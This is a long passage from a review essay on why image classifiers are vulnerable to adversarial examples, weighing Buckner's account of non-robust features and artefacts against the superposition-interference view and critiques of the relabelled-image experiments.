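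In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a longer preprint of the argument, he gives an example from his own life. While he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of view. He had no other auras during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. Nobody would call the aura a property of the forest, but a classifier trained on his visual experience would have been right to use it.

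Neural networks produce some kinds of artefacts. Early image generators often covered their pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced it to an interaction between the data and the spacing at which the network applied one of its operations, and using a different operation reduced it. Buckner thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the later layers of classifiers contain predictive artefacts too. His examples come from other instruments and from image generators, so they make this hypothesis plausible but don't show that any particular non-robust feature is an artefact.

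### Sorting artefacts from patterns that people cannot see

Buckner proposes to classify the features of a network by asking, in order:

1. Does the feature reliably predict the class? Researchers already check this with images that the network has not seen.
2. Can people make sense of it?
3. If they cannot, is it an artefact or a pattern inherent in the data?

He treats robust features as the ones people can make sense of, and non-robust features as the rest. Ilyas and colleagues instead define the terms only by what happens to a feature's correlation with the label under attack. A weighted sum of pixels might mean nothing to anyone and still stay correlated with the label under every allowed perturbation. His last question is the important one for this debate, and it makes sense with either definition.

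People's inability to see a pattern does not settle that question. Some animals, including birds, have four types of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to a person may look striking to a bird because of real contrast that the person cannot see. Buckner connects this to a puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so it is unclear why the evidence should support "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds are grue". W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the properties that helped their ancestors to predict things. But that gives no reason to think evolution prepared anybody for protein folding or particle physics, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow the inborn sense of similarity.

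Buckner first tries to sort non-robust features using a distinction from Gabriel Goh, another commentator on Ilyas and colleagues. Goh described "ensembles", which combine many weak features into a useful one, and "containments", which mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner would keep ensembles and treat containments as artefacts, because a classifier could always replace a containment with its useful part. Buckner calls the combined feature in an ensemble robust, but it need not be, as feature B in the worked example shows. Engstrom and colleagues reply that containments cannot explain the permuted-label result. Perturbing a containment flips only its useless part and leaves the useful part unchanged but paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would fail on clean images.

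Buckner's main practical test is triangulation, which he takes from sociology. When no single method is trustworthy, researchers ask the same question with several very different methods and trust an answer they get repeatedly. If networks with different architectures and training settings all learn the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The results of Ilyas and colleagues held when the second network had a different architecture from the first. This is only a modest success on the test, because the networks still shared their training photographs and objective, and either could produce a common artefact. On the view that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training objective, they would fail a wider test that also varied the objective. Buckner admits that researchers need some idea of what produces an artefact before they know which settings to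 vary.

The preprint suggests intervention as another test. Treating the migraine would not change the forest, which is a good reason to deny that the aura is part of the forest. A pattern that a network finds in protein chains would pass the test if scientists could use it to produce the folds they want. Buckner concedes that the test may be too strict for some sciences. It also works poorly for photographs. It does not distinguish a cat's ears from a faint texture, because editing the pixels of either leaves the cat unchanged.

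### Replies from philosophers

Later philosophical work has mostly accepted that networks may find predictive patterns that people cannot grasp, and has argued about what follows. Boge (2024) complains in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that Buckner treats this more as an opportunity than as a problem. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds for good reasons that people lack the concepts to understand.

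One of Buckner's examples shows a difficulty for his programme. Researchers trained a network to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum and found that two of its internal units tracked the two physical constants that govern the motion. They could recognise this only because they already knew which constants to plot the units against. Nobody knows what to plot an unfamiliar feature against, so deciding whether it is an artefact may require the understanding that the classification was supposed to provide.

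Buckner (2021) went further than in his earlier work and argued that the labels networks give adversarial examples may be correct. He drew partly on experiments by Zhou and Firestone, in which people guessed at rates well above chance which labels a network would give adversarial images. Boge answers that these images are a selected subset on which people and networks still partly agree. He finds it far-fetched to credit a network with alien concepts when a tiny change to an image completely changes the label it gives, and compares such a network to a police officer whom a fugitive could fool with a little make-up. His argument concerns whether networks have concepts, and he leaves open whether the patterns they respond to predict the class. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, even treat the results of Ilyas and colleagues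 as a sign that networks might arrive at concepts that physicists lack.

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that adversarial examples show that networks often fail to learn how important each feature is relative to the others. Even if a classifier detects a "gibbonish" pattern in a panda's fur, the animal's shape should outweigh it. He grants that networks use reliable patterns that people ignore, and regards the nature of those patterns as an open question.

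On this account the features are real and the bug lies in how the network weights them. But whether a weighting is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. In the worked example, a classifier that always let the robust feature A override the fragile feature B would be less accurate on clean inputs than one that combined the two. Relying on B is therefore correct by the standard of ordinary training. It is a bug only if we also require the network to withstand attacks or classify images as people do, which ordinary training does not.

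### What would count against useful non-robust features

Nakkiran's results, as he presents them, show that bugs can produce adversarial examples too, but don't rule out non-robust features as a source. To challenge the role of non-robust features, a defender of the bug view would have to show that ordinary attacks such as PGD work mainly through bugs. A training method that made networks resistant to PGD without reducing clean accuracy would be evidence for this, since bugs contribute nothing to accuracy. So would an explanation of how networks trained on relabelled PGD images could learn the true classes if the perturbations contained no predictive, fragile patterns.

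Calling a predictive pattern an artefact does not refute the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, because a predictive artefact is still a useful feature. Defenders of the artefact view would have to show that the pattern stops predicting when the process that produced it changes. Traces of a particular camera, for example, should stop being predictive on photographs from other cameras. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled images did about as well on CIFAR-10.1 as one would hope, but the makers of CIFAR-10.1 deliberately imitated how CIFAR-10 was made, so this result does little to rule out artefacts.

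If the pattern comes from the network's own processing, it may resemble the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when a finite Fourier series approximates a jump in a signal. The overshoot adds no information about the jump, so an engineer who can see the jump directly loses nothing by ignoring it. If non-robust features were like this, a classifier could drop them and recover the same information from robust ones. But adversarially trained networks have so far tended to lose accuracy on clean images when training images are plentiful. This suggests that at least some of the information is available only from non-robust features, unless adversarial training does some other harm.

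## The case that perturbations exploit interference between features

If networks are vulnerable because features in superposition interfere with one another, an attacker does not have to add anything that predicts the target class. The vulnerability could result from packing many useful features into a limited space, even without overfitting or wrong labels.

### How negligible overlaps add up

Suppose that a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length one and multiplied by that feature's activation a. To read off how strongly feature j is present, the network projects h onto vⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

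vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is feature j's own activation. The second is interference from the other features, each of which contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with j (the cosine of the angle between the two directions). A threshold can filter out this interference on ordinary images, where few features are active, but it works much less well against an attacker who chooses which features to activate.

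Take a layer with 400 dimensions and a feature for "cat". Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.05, so let 2,000 other features overlap with "cat" by +0.05 and another 2,000 by −0.05. The network treats a cat as present when the "cat" readout exceeds 0.5.

A photograph of a dog activates eight of these other features at strength 1. Even if all eight had positive overlaps, the readout for "cat" would be only 0.4. Suppose four of the overlaps are positive and four negative, so that the readout is zero. The attacker raises each of the 2,000 features with positive overlap by 0.006. Each one adds only 0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0003 to the readout, but together they add 0.6, and the network detects a cat.

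The attacker's change has a Euclidean length of 0.006 × √2,000, or about 0.27, which is less than a tenth of the length of the original eight activations (√8, or about 2.83). If the attacker had raised 2,000 features at random, the positive and negative overlaps would have nearly cancelled, typically leaving a total of about 0.01. This would explain why random noise does far less harm than a computed perturbation of the same size.

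Feature B in the earlier worked example was similarly fragile because it added up a hundred weak signals, but each of those signals predicted the label. Here the 2,000 features may have nothing to do with cats in the data, and they affect the answer only because of how this particular network happened to represent them.

The example also lets the attacker adjust each feature directly, whereas someone attacking a real network changes pixels, which affect the features only through the layers in between. Gorton and Lewis think these layers make the network more vulnerable, because spurious activity in one layer becomes input to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

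### Superposition and vulnerability in toy models

The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, such a network reconstructs the first feature by giving it a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. With superposition, those zeros become small positive and negative numbers, which an attacker can exploit. More data would not necessarily help, because if features are sparse enough, superposition gives the best reconstruction even with unlimited data.

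Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations one tenth as long as an average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability to them more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but they needed attacks 80% as long as the input to remove it completely. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks.

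Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiments with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appears. They trained 30 networks, ranging from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each was present a tenth of the time. A learned feature's weight vector has a length of about one, so the sum of all squared weights roughly equals the number of features the network represents. Dividing that sum by the number of hidden units gives the number of features per dimension.

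When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and were more vulnerable to perturbations one tenth as long as the input. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because inputs with fewer active features switch on fewer output units, which gives an attacker less to exploit.

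They then tested the reverse by training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In the networks they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large after standard training as after adversarial training. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the standard network but not in the robust one.

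The number of features per dimension does not fully explain vulnerability, even in these small networks. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but one possible reason is that each feature in such a pair interferes only with the other, and the output units cut off this negative interference at zero. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

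### Robust ImageNet models

Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in real networks, using ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand perturbations of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the classifiers' activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. An SAE that can use only a fixed number of directions for each input should reconstruct the activations less accurately if the network has more features packed together.

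When Gorton and Lewis held the number of active directions at 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately. They take this as a sign that robust training reduced superposition, and could think of no other change that would lower the error. Another possible explanation is that robust models discard fine detail. Their activations might then vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

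Attacked images also activated more SAE directions than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 on average, and an image attacked with PGD activated 351. This increase would be expected if the attack worked by slightly changing many interfering features, but it could also occur if perturbations add useful non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. It could also occur simply because attacked images produce unusual activations, which an SAE trained on ordinary images may need more directions to describe.

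Gorton and Lewis admit that they cannot change superposition in a real model to measure the effect on its robustness. Their ImageNet experiment therefore tests only whether robustness affects superposition, and the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy networks.

### Calculating the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier simple enough to calculate the best attack on it. Each input contains several numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. The network turns an input x into m hidden numbers h = Ux, with m smaller than k, and gives each class c the score w_c · h. Because they knew the rule for the correct class, they could recompute the correct class after every attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

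Suppose that an attacker wants to move an input from class s to class t using a perturbation of limited Euclidean length. The best choice is

δ ∝ Uᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The attacker wants to increase the score of t minus the score of s, which after the attack is (wₜ − wₛ) · (Ux + Uδ). Only the Uδ term depends on δ, and it contributes the dot product of δ with the fixed vector Uᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Uᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

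The attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its direction and wₜ − wₛ. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with this push is zero and the attack doesn't change its inputs. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2 and the attack lowers its inputs sharply, although class 3 is neither the source nor the target. The two networks have the same number of dimensions and differ only in the direction of class 3.

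PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions. But the similarity should be about as high in a network with no superposition. In a linear network, the gradient that PGD follows is a weighted mixture of the class directions, and when only two classes are in contention, it points exactly along the formula's direction.

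The controls are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored them at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each tested size produced no successful attack. Any perturbation large enough to change the answer had also changed the correct class. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

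| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(With one class per dimension, the figures fall short of 100% although no attack counted as successful, presumably because accuracy also suffers from inputs that the network already got wrong or whose correct class the perturbation changed.)

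These figures help address a concern that Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, had raised about the earlier toy results. He suggested that a network that learns more features might be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use, however the network stores them. The number of classes alone can't explain why ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy while eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%.

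### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the same geometry matters for photographs. They trained vision transformers from scratch and inserted a bottleneck, a narrow layer of m numbers, just before the class scores. Their theory predicts that an attack making the model classify a truck as a car should also raise the scores of some unrelated classes and lower others, depending on how each class's direction overlaps with "car minus truck". In one example, the perturbation raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

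For each successful attack they compared the predicted push on every class with the actual one. They left out the source and target classes, which would have agreed by construction. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2/255 per pixel value:

| Bottleneck width m | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual push | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
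| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Poor accuracy at narrow widths does not explain the pattern, because a ResNet-50 kept at least 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every width and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

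Ordinary networks have no such bottleneck, but regularisation can have a similar effect. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The layer before the class scores had 384 dimensions. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in that layer's activations (after a suitable rotation) fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

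Part of the correlation is built into the measurement. With m = 2, the network computes all ten class scores from the same two numbers, so a push from "truck" towards "car" almost inevitably changes the other eight scores in roughly the predicted proportions. The experiment shows that attacks have these side effects, but it doesn't show that the side effects are why the attacks succeed.

The last column of the table is a problem for the view that perturbations exploit interference between features. Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. As a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use the column to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of a network with too little capacity. Accuracy on images with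 ordinary corruptions such as blur rose with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Their conclusion seems right, but the same figures suggest that overlap between class directions in the final layer isn't what makes these classifiers vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers might be, though measuring it would require finding the features there first.

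Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and they expect interference to be the main weakness in some networks and a secondary one in others. Their toy classifier supports sufficiency well, since attacks appeared with superposition and disappeared without it.

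### Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce superposition, as it did in the toy networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this on a range of image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and found that adversarial training sometimes increased superposition.

They too relied on SAEs, but measured how evenly a network spreads its activity over the SAE's directions instead of how well the SAE reconstructs it. Each direction i has a share pᵢ of the total activation, and the effective number of features is

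F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

If eight directions have equal shares of the activation, F = 8, but if one of them has nearly all of it, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. On toy models, where reference values were available for checking, the measure correlated with them at 0.94.

How adversarial training changed the effective number of features depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. In networks separating only two classes of simple images, the number rose by up to 100%. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed this network to a quarter of its width, the gain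 in the deep layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while a network without it has to give some up. This would reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 models had much less spare capacity because they had to separate a thousand ImageNet classes. Some results fit this interpretation less well. For example, moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features before stronger training lowered it, and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for that.

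The finding shows that more features do not always mean less robustness, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues report most of these changes relative to each network's starting point, and a wide network might double its effective features and still have room to keep them apart. F measures how activity is distributed, not how much the feature directions overlap, so a network could gain features while reducing the interference between them. F also depends on the quality of the SAE, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparing networks, not for counting features.

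Casper also objects on the basis of network shape. A narrow layer that carries as much information as a wide one must pack it more densely. If dense packing made networks vulnerable, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with similar performance and the same number of parameters. He cites 2022 work by Huang and colleagues that found the opposite.

Defenders can answer that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons might have about the same amount of superposition, because the deeper one can spread its features over more layers. Casper's argument depends on each narrow layer representing as many features as each wide one, which nobody has shown. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that interference compounds from layer to layer, since deeper networks should then be more vulnerable. Depth also changes many other things about a network,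 so the comparison is indirect evidence either way.

### What this view makes of the mislabelled images

An account based on interference also has to explain why networks trained on relabelled adversarial images learned to classify clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", where a circuit is a part of a network that computes something. A perturbation would then be a mixture of many real features, each slightly raised, and not a feature itself.

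The "cat" example shows a gap in this explanation, because the 2,000 features the attacker raises may have nothing to do with cats. A second network trained on such images with the label "cat" could learn to associate the mixture with cats, but this would not help it recognise cats in clean photographs, which would not contain the mixture. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and hardly affected others, fit this description well. However, networks trained on ordinary PGD perturbations did learn the true classes, so those perturbations must also contain something that real members of the target class have.

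The attacker may raise the target's own features along with the interfering ones. In the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, the target class overlaps completely with itself, so the best attack usually adds a fair amount to the target's own inputs. Relabelled inputs would then contain a little real evidence for their new labels. In photographs, that evidence might be faint robust features, as some critics of the relabelling experiment suspect.

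The overlaps might also reflect the data. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks gave features that occur together perpendicular directions if there was room, and nearby directions if there was not. Suppose a crowded network stores a certain fur texture close to "cat" because the two often appear together. An attacker who slightly strengthens the texture then raises the readout for "cat" through interference, and also adds something that does go with cats. The mixture as a whole predicts the class and a small perturbation can create it, so it is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, even though no single direction in the network represents it.

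The two views would still differ on where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness by the data and the allowed perturbations, without reference to any network. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be brittle in a network where it interferes with others, but robust in one that stores it at right angles to everything relevant to the decision. If so, a network with enough room could become robust without giving up any useful feature, whereas one that relies on features that are non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense would have to stop using them.

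Gorton and Lewis did not test their interpretation of the mislabelled images, which they give in one row of a table. Stevinson and colleagues did not train networks on relabelled images either. Their toy classifier would suit such a test because the experimenter knows every feature in it. One could attack its inputs, relabel them, train a second network on them, and see whether that network's accuracy on clean inputs depends on how closely the overlaps in the first network follow the correlations in the data.

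## What training on mislabelled adversarial images proves

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on images that looked mislabelled. The networks then classified clean CIFAR-10 photographs with 63.3% accuracy when the training labels were random and 43.7% when the labels followed a fixed rule. These scores are evidence for useful non-robust features only if the networks learned the classes from the perturbations and what they learned was fragile. Goh (2019) questioned whether it was fragile in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new networks were copying the network that had supplied the perturbations.

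### Faint robust features in the perturbations

A small perturbation can't make a robust feature indicate the wrong class, but it can shift the feature slightly. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature f that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. If the labels are random, f agrees with them as often as it disagrees, so the average of f times the label is zero. The attack then raises f by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", so the average becomes 0.1.

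A linear classifier trained on these pictures gives f a small positive weight, which is enough to classify every clean picture correctly, because f is 1 or −1 on clean pictures. Even a small leak of a robust feature can therefore produce high test accuracy. If the attacker swaps the labels instead, the average goes from −1 to −0.9. The leak is just as large, but the classifier still gives f a negative weight and gets every clean picture wrong. The permuted-label set is therefore stronger evidence than the random-label set.

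Goh measured how much accuracy leakage could provide. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one per class, each a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length 0.25 changes w·x by exactly 0.25 times the length of w, so he could calculate the features' robustness without attacks. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features. On clean test images, where guessing scores 10%, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set but only 6.81% after training on the permuted-label set.

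Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10. He probably read the wrong column of their table, since their figure for Restricted ImageNet is 87.9%. His other total, 44%, does match CIFAR-10. The correction makes leakage more important. The robust features score 13.5 percentage points above the 10% expected by guessing, which is about a quarter of the full network's 53.3-point gain. The 88% total would suggest about a sixth. Goh also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because the features of a robust deep network might leak more.

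Goh's scores are close to the 25.2% and 5.8% that Ilyas and colleagues got with perturbations computed against a robust model. He certified his features as robust only to perturbations up to a length of 0.25, while those in the training sets could be twice as long, so some of the features might not be robust at that length. But his below-chance score on the permuted-label set suggests that the features mostly still indicated the original class.

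Engstrom and colleagues accept that robust features can leak into the random-label set, but they still see the set as evidence that PGD alters features in the data and that networks can learn from images that look mislabelled to people. Goh finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy on the permuted-label set. Goh's caution about leakage also applies to the 59% that Mouton and colleagues reported on tissue images in 2026, because they too chose the target classes at random.

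Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) point out in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* that useful information can also leak from the photographs themselves. A frog picture relabelled "horse" might have a real horse in the background. To exclude this, they added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. Networks trained on the result recognised between 28% and 33% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and between 26% and 30% of the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 the networks did no better than guessing, possibly because noise is too unlike photographs. Using noise rules out background objects but not the leakage that Goh measured, because a perturbation can add a faint robust feature to noise too.

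All of these experiments treat robust and non-robust features as separable. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) claimed that the two may be entangled, according to Kumano and colleagues. Suppose a network treats a fine fur texture as evidence of a deer only when it appears on a deer-shaped outline. Adding the texture to a cat picture would then do little to make the network see a deer, so an attack would be unlikely to add it, and a network trained on the relabelled pictures would not learn it. In that case, the 43.7% would underestimate how useful non-robust features are in real photographs. To reach that score, though, the new network must still have learned some patterns that it could detect on the wrong animal.

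### Copying the first network

In distillation, a new network learns to imitate an old one by training on the old one's outputs. Wallace argues that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation, and that it works without the perturbations.

To demonstrate this, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He relabelled all 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and discarded the images it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% on the test set.

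In another experiment, Wallace used a network that recognised MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy to label the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91.04% of the handwritten digits. This rose to 94.5% when he normalised the clothing images with the mean and variance of the digits.

In both of these experiments, the labels depended on the pictures because they were the old network's answers. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on a green background "frog". A new network can learn the same association from that mistake, and it will often classify real frogs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues instead chose their labels at random or by a fixed rule. Without perturbations, the random labels would be unrelated to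 the pictures, and a network trained on them would do no better than chance. Wallace's results therefore show that networks can learn from another network's mistakes, but not that the perturbations were unnecessary in the original experiment.

The perturbations might still pass on the old network's function. The new network could not simply have copied the old one's weights, because the experiment also worked with different architectures. It could have copied the features the old network used, but Engstrom and colleagues accept this, since it is their own hypothesis. If those features had been useless on new photographs, the new network would have been useless on them too.

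This reply depends on testing with new photographs, because perturbations can also pass on what the first network merely memorised. Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a small network to fit them all. He then created adversarial examples by moving each coordinate by up to 0.12. He trained a second network on the examples that changed the first network's prediction, labelling each with that wrong prediction. The second network predicted the original label for 23 of the 32 original points.

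Kumano and colleagues ran a similar test in up to 10,000 dimensions. Their first network learned random labels for random inputs, and their second trained on fresh noise with perturbations added. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise inputs, the second network gave the original label for 99% of the first network's training inputs, which it had never seen. With the same noise but no perturbations, it scored about 50%. No feature could predict these labels on new inputs, so the perturbations must have carried information about the particular training set. Memorisation can't explain the CIFAR-10 result in this way, because neither network trained on the test photographs.

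Engstrom and colleagues also deny that training on enough of a network's outputs will always reproduce that network. A few labelled points can determine a linear classifier, but deep networks are far more flexible, and Milli and colleagues could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random inputs. Engstrom and colleagues regard Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations as a disproof, because the perturbations nearly always fooled the first network, but a new network trained on the perturbed images did not learn the true classes. This counterexample is less decisive than they suggest, because Nakkiran's attack may also have strengthened features of the original class.

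Distillation is a reasonable description of how the new network learns, and it is consistent with the claim that the copied features are useful. It doesn't show whether those features are robust, because a network could copy robust or non-robust features from randomly labelled images. The case for non-robust features therefore still depends mainly on the permuted-label set.

### What the theory proves

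Kumano and colleagues also explained mathematically how a network can learn from perturbations. They considered a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on inputs nearly at right angles to one another. Its decision boundary is then the same as that of a linear function, and the best perturbation towards class t (+1 or −1) is

η = ε · t · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖

Here the xₖ are the training inputs, the yₖ their labels, and the λₖ positive weights. The perturbation, which may look like noise, adds a little of every training input from the target class and subtracts a little of every input from the other class.

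When a second network trains on the relabelled inputs, its decision function has one part from the mislabelled inputs themselves and another from the perturbations. The perturbation part equals the first network's function multiplied by a positive number that grows with ε. If the labels are random, the contributions of the mislabelled inputs largely cancel out, so with enough inputs the perturbation part dominates and the two networks classify most new inputs the same way. They may differ on an input that closely resembles a few training inputs and has little in common with the rest.

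Swapped labels, the two-class version of the permuted-label set, are harder. Suppose the N training inputs are exactly perpendicular and all have length R. When every label is swapped, the mislabelled inputs push the second network towards the wrong answer, and the perturbations outweigh them only if ε exceeds R/√N. That is also the distance from each training input to the first network's boundary, so the perturbations must be large enough to change the first network's answer. The proof requires a smaller ε. In this special case, the theorem for random labels describes the leakage of a robust feature, at least as measured on the training inputs.

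To deal with swapped labels, Kumano and colleagues had to add the assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. They also say that they do not consider whether the patterns in perturbations are robust. Their proof therefore supports the claim that perturbations carry class information, but it can't show that this information is fragile. The proof also requires so little overlap between training inputs that there can be no more inputs than dimensions. This excludes CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions.

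Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed the restrictions on the data and the perturbation size but required a very wide hidden layer. The required width grows with the square of the number of input dimensions. In such a network, training hardly changes which hidden units respond to a given input. The perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of the training inputs. In their experiments on high-dimensional Gaussian data, about 100 hidden units were enough to confirm the theorems.

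They proved that, with high probability, the second network gives the same answer as the first on any input that meets three conditions. Two require simplified versions of the networks' decision functions to be far enough from zero, which is easier with more dimensions, more training inputs and larger perturbations. The third requires the two simplified functions to have the same sign. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but anyone with the training inputs and perturbations can check whether it holds. If the probability that a random hidden unit responds to both inputs in a pair were the same for every pair, the two functions would be proportional and the third condition would always hold.

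Kumano and colleagues ask only whether the second network mimics the first, and do not require the first to be accurate. Their theorem is therefore a mathematical version of the distillation account. Whether the copied function is useful on new images has to be tested experimentally.

### Which patterns a network prefers

After training on the permuted-label set, a network that gives clean images their true labels more often than the shifted ones has learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD had added only a trace of non-robust features, the network would mostly have learned from the visible content. CIFAR-10 experiments have given mixed results:

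| Experiment | Limit on the perturbation | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Euclidean length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | Euclidean length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues | Euclidean length | 42.8% | not given |
| Kumano and colleagues | Change per pixel value | 51.5% | not given |
| Kumano and colleagues | Number of pixels changed | 16.8% | not given |

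The visible content had the stronger effect in Nakkiran's experiment with a per-pixel limit, but it does not always do so under this kind of limit. In the corresponding experiment by Kumano and colleagues, 51.5% of the answers were the true label, so at most 48.5% were the shifted label.

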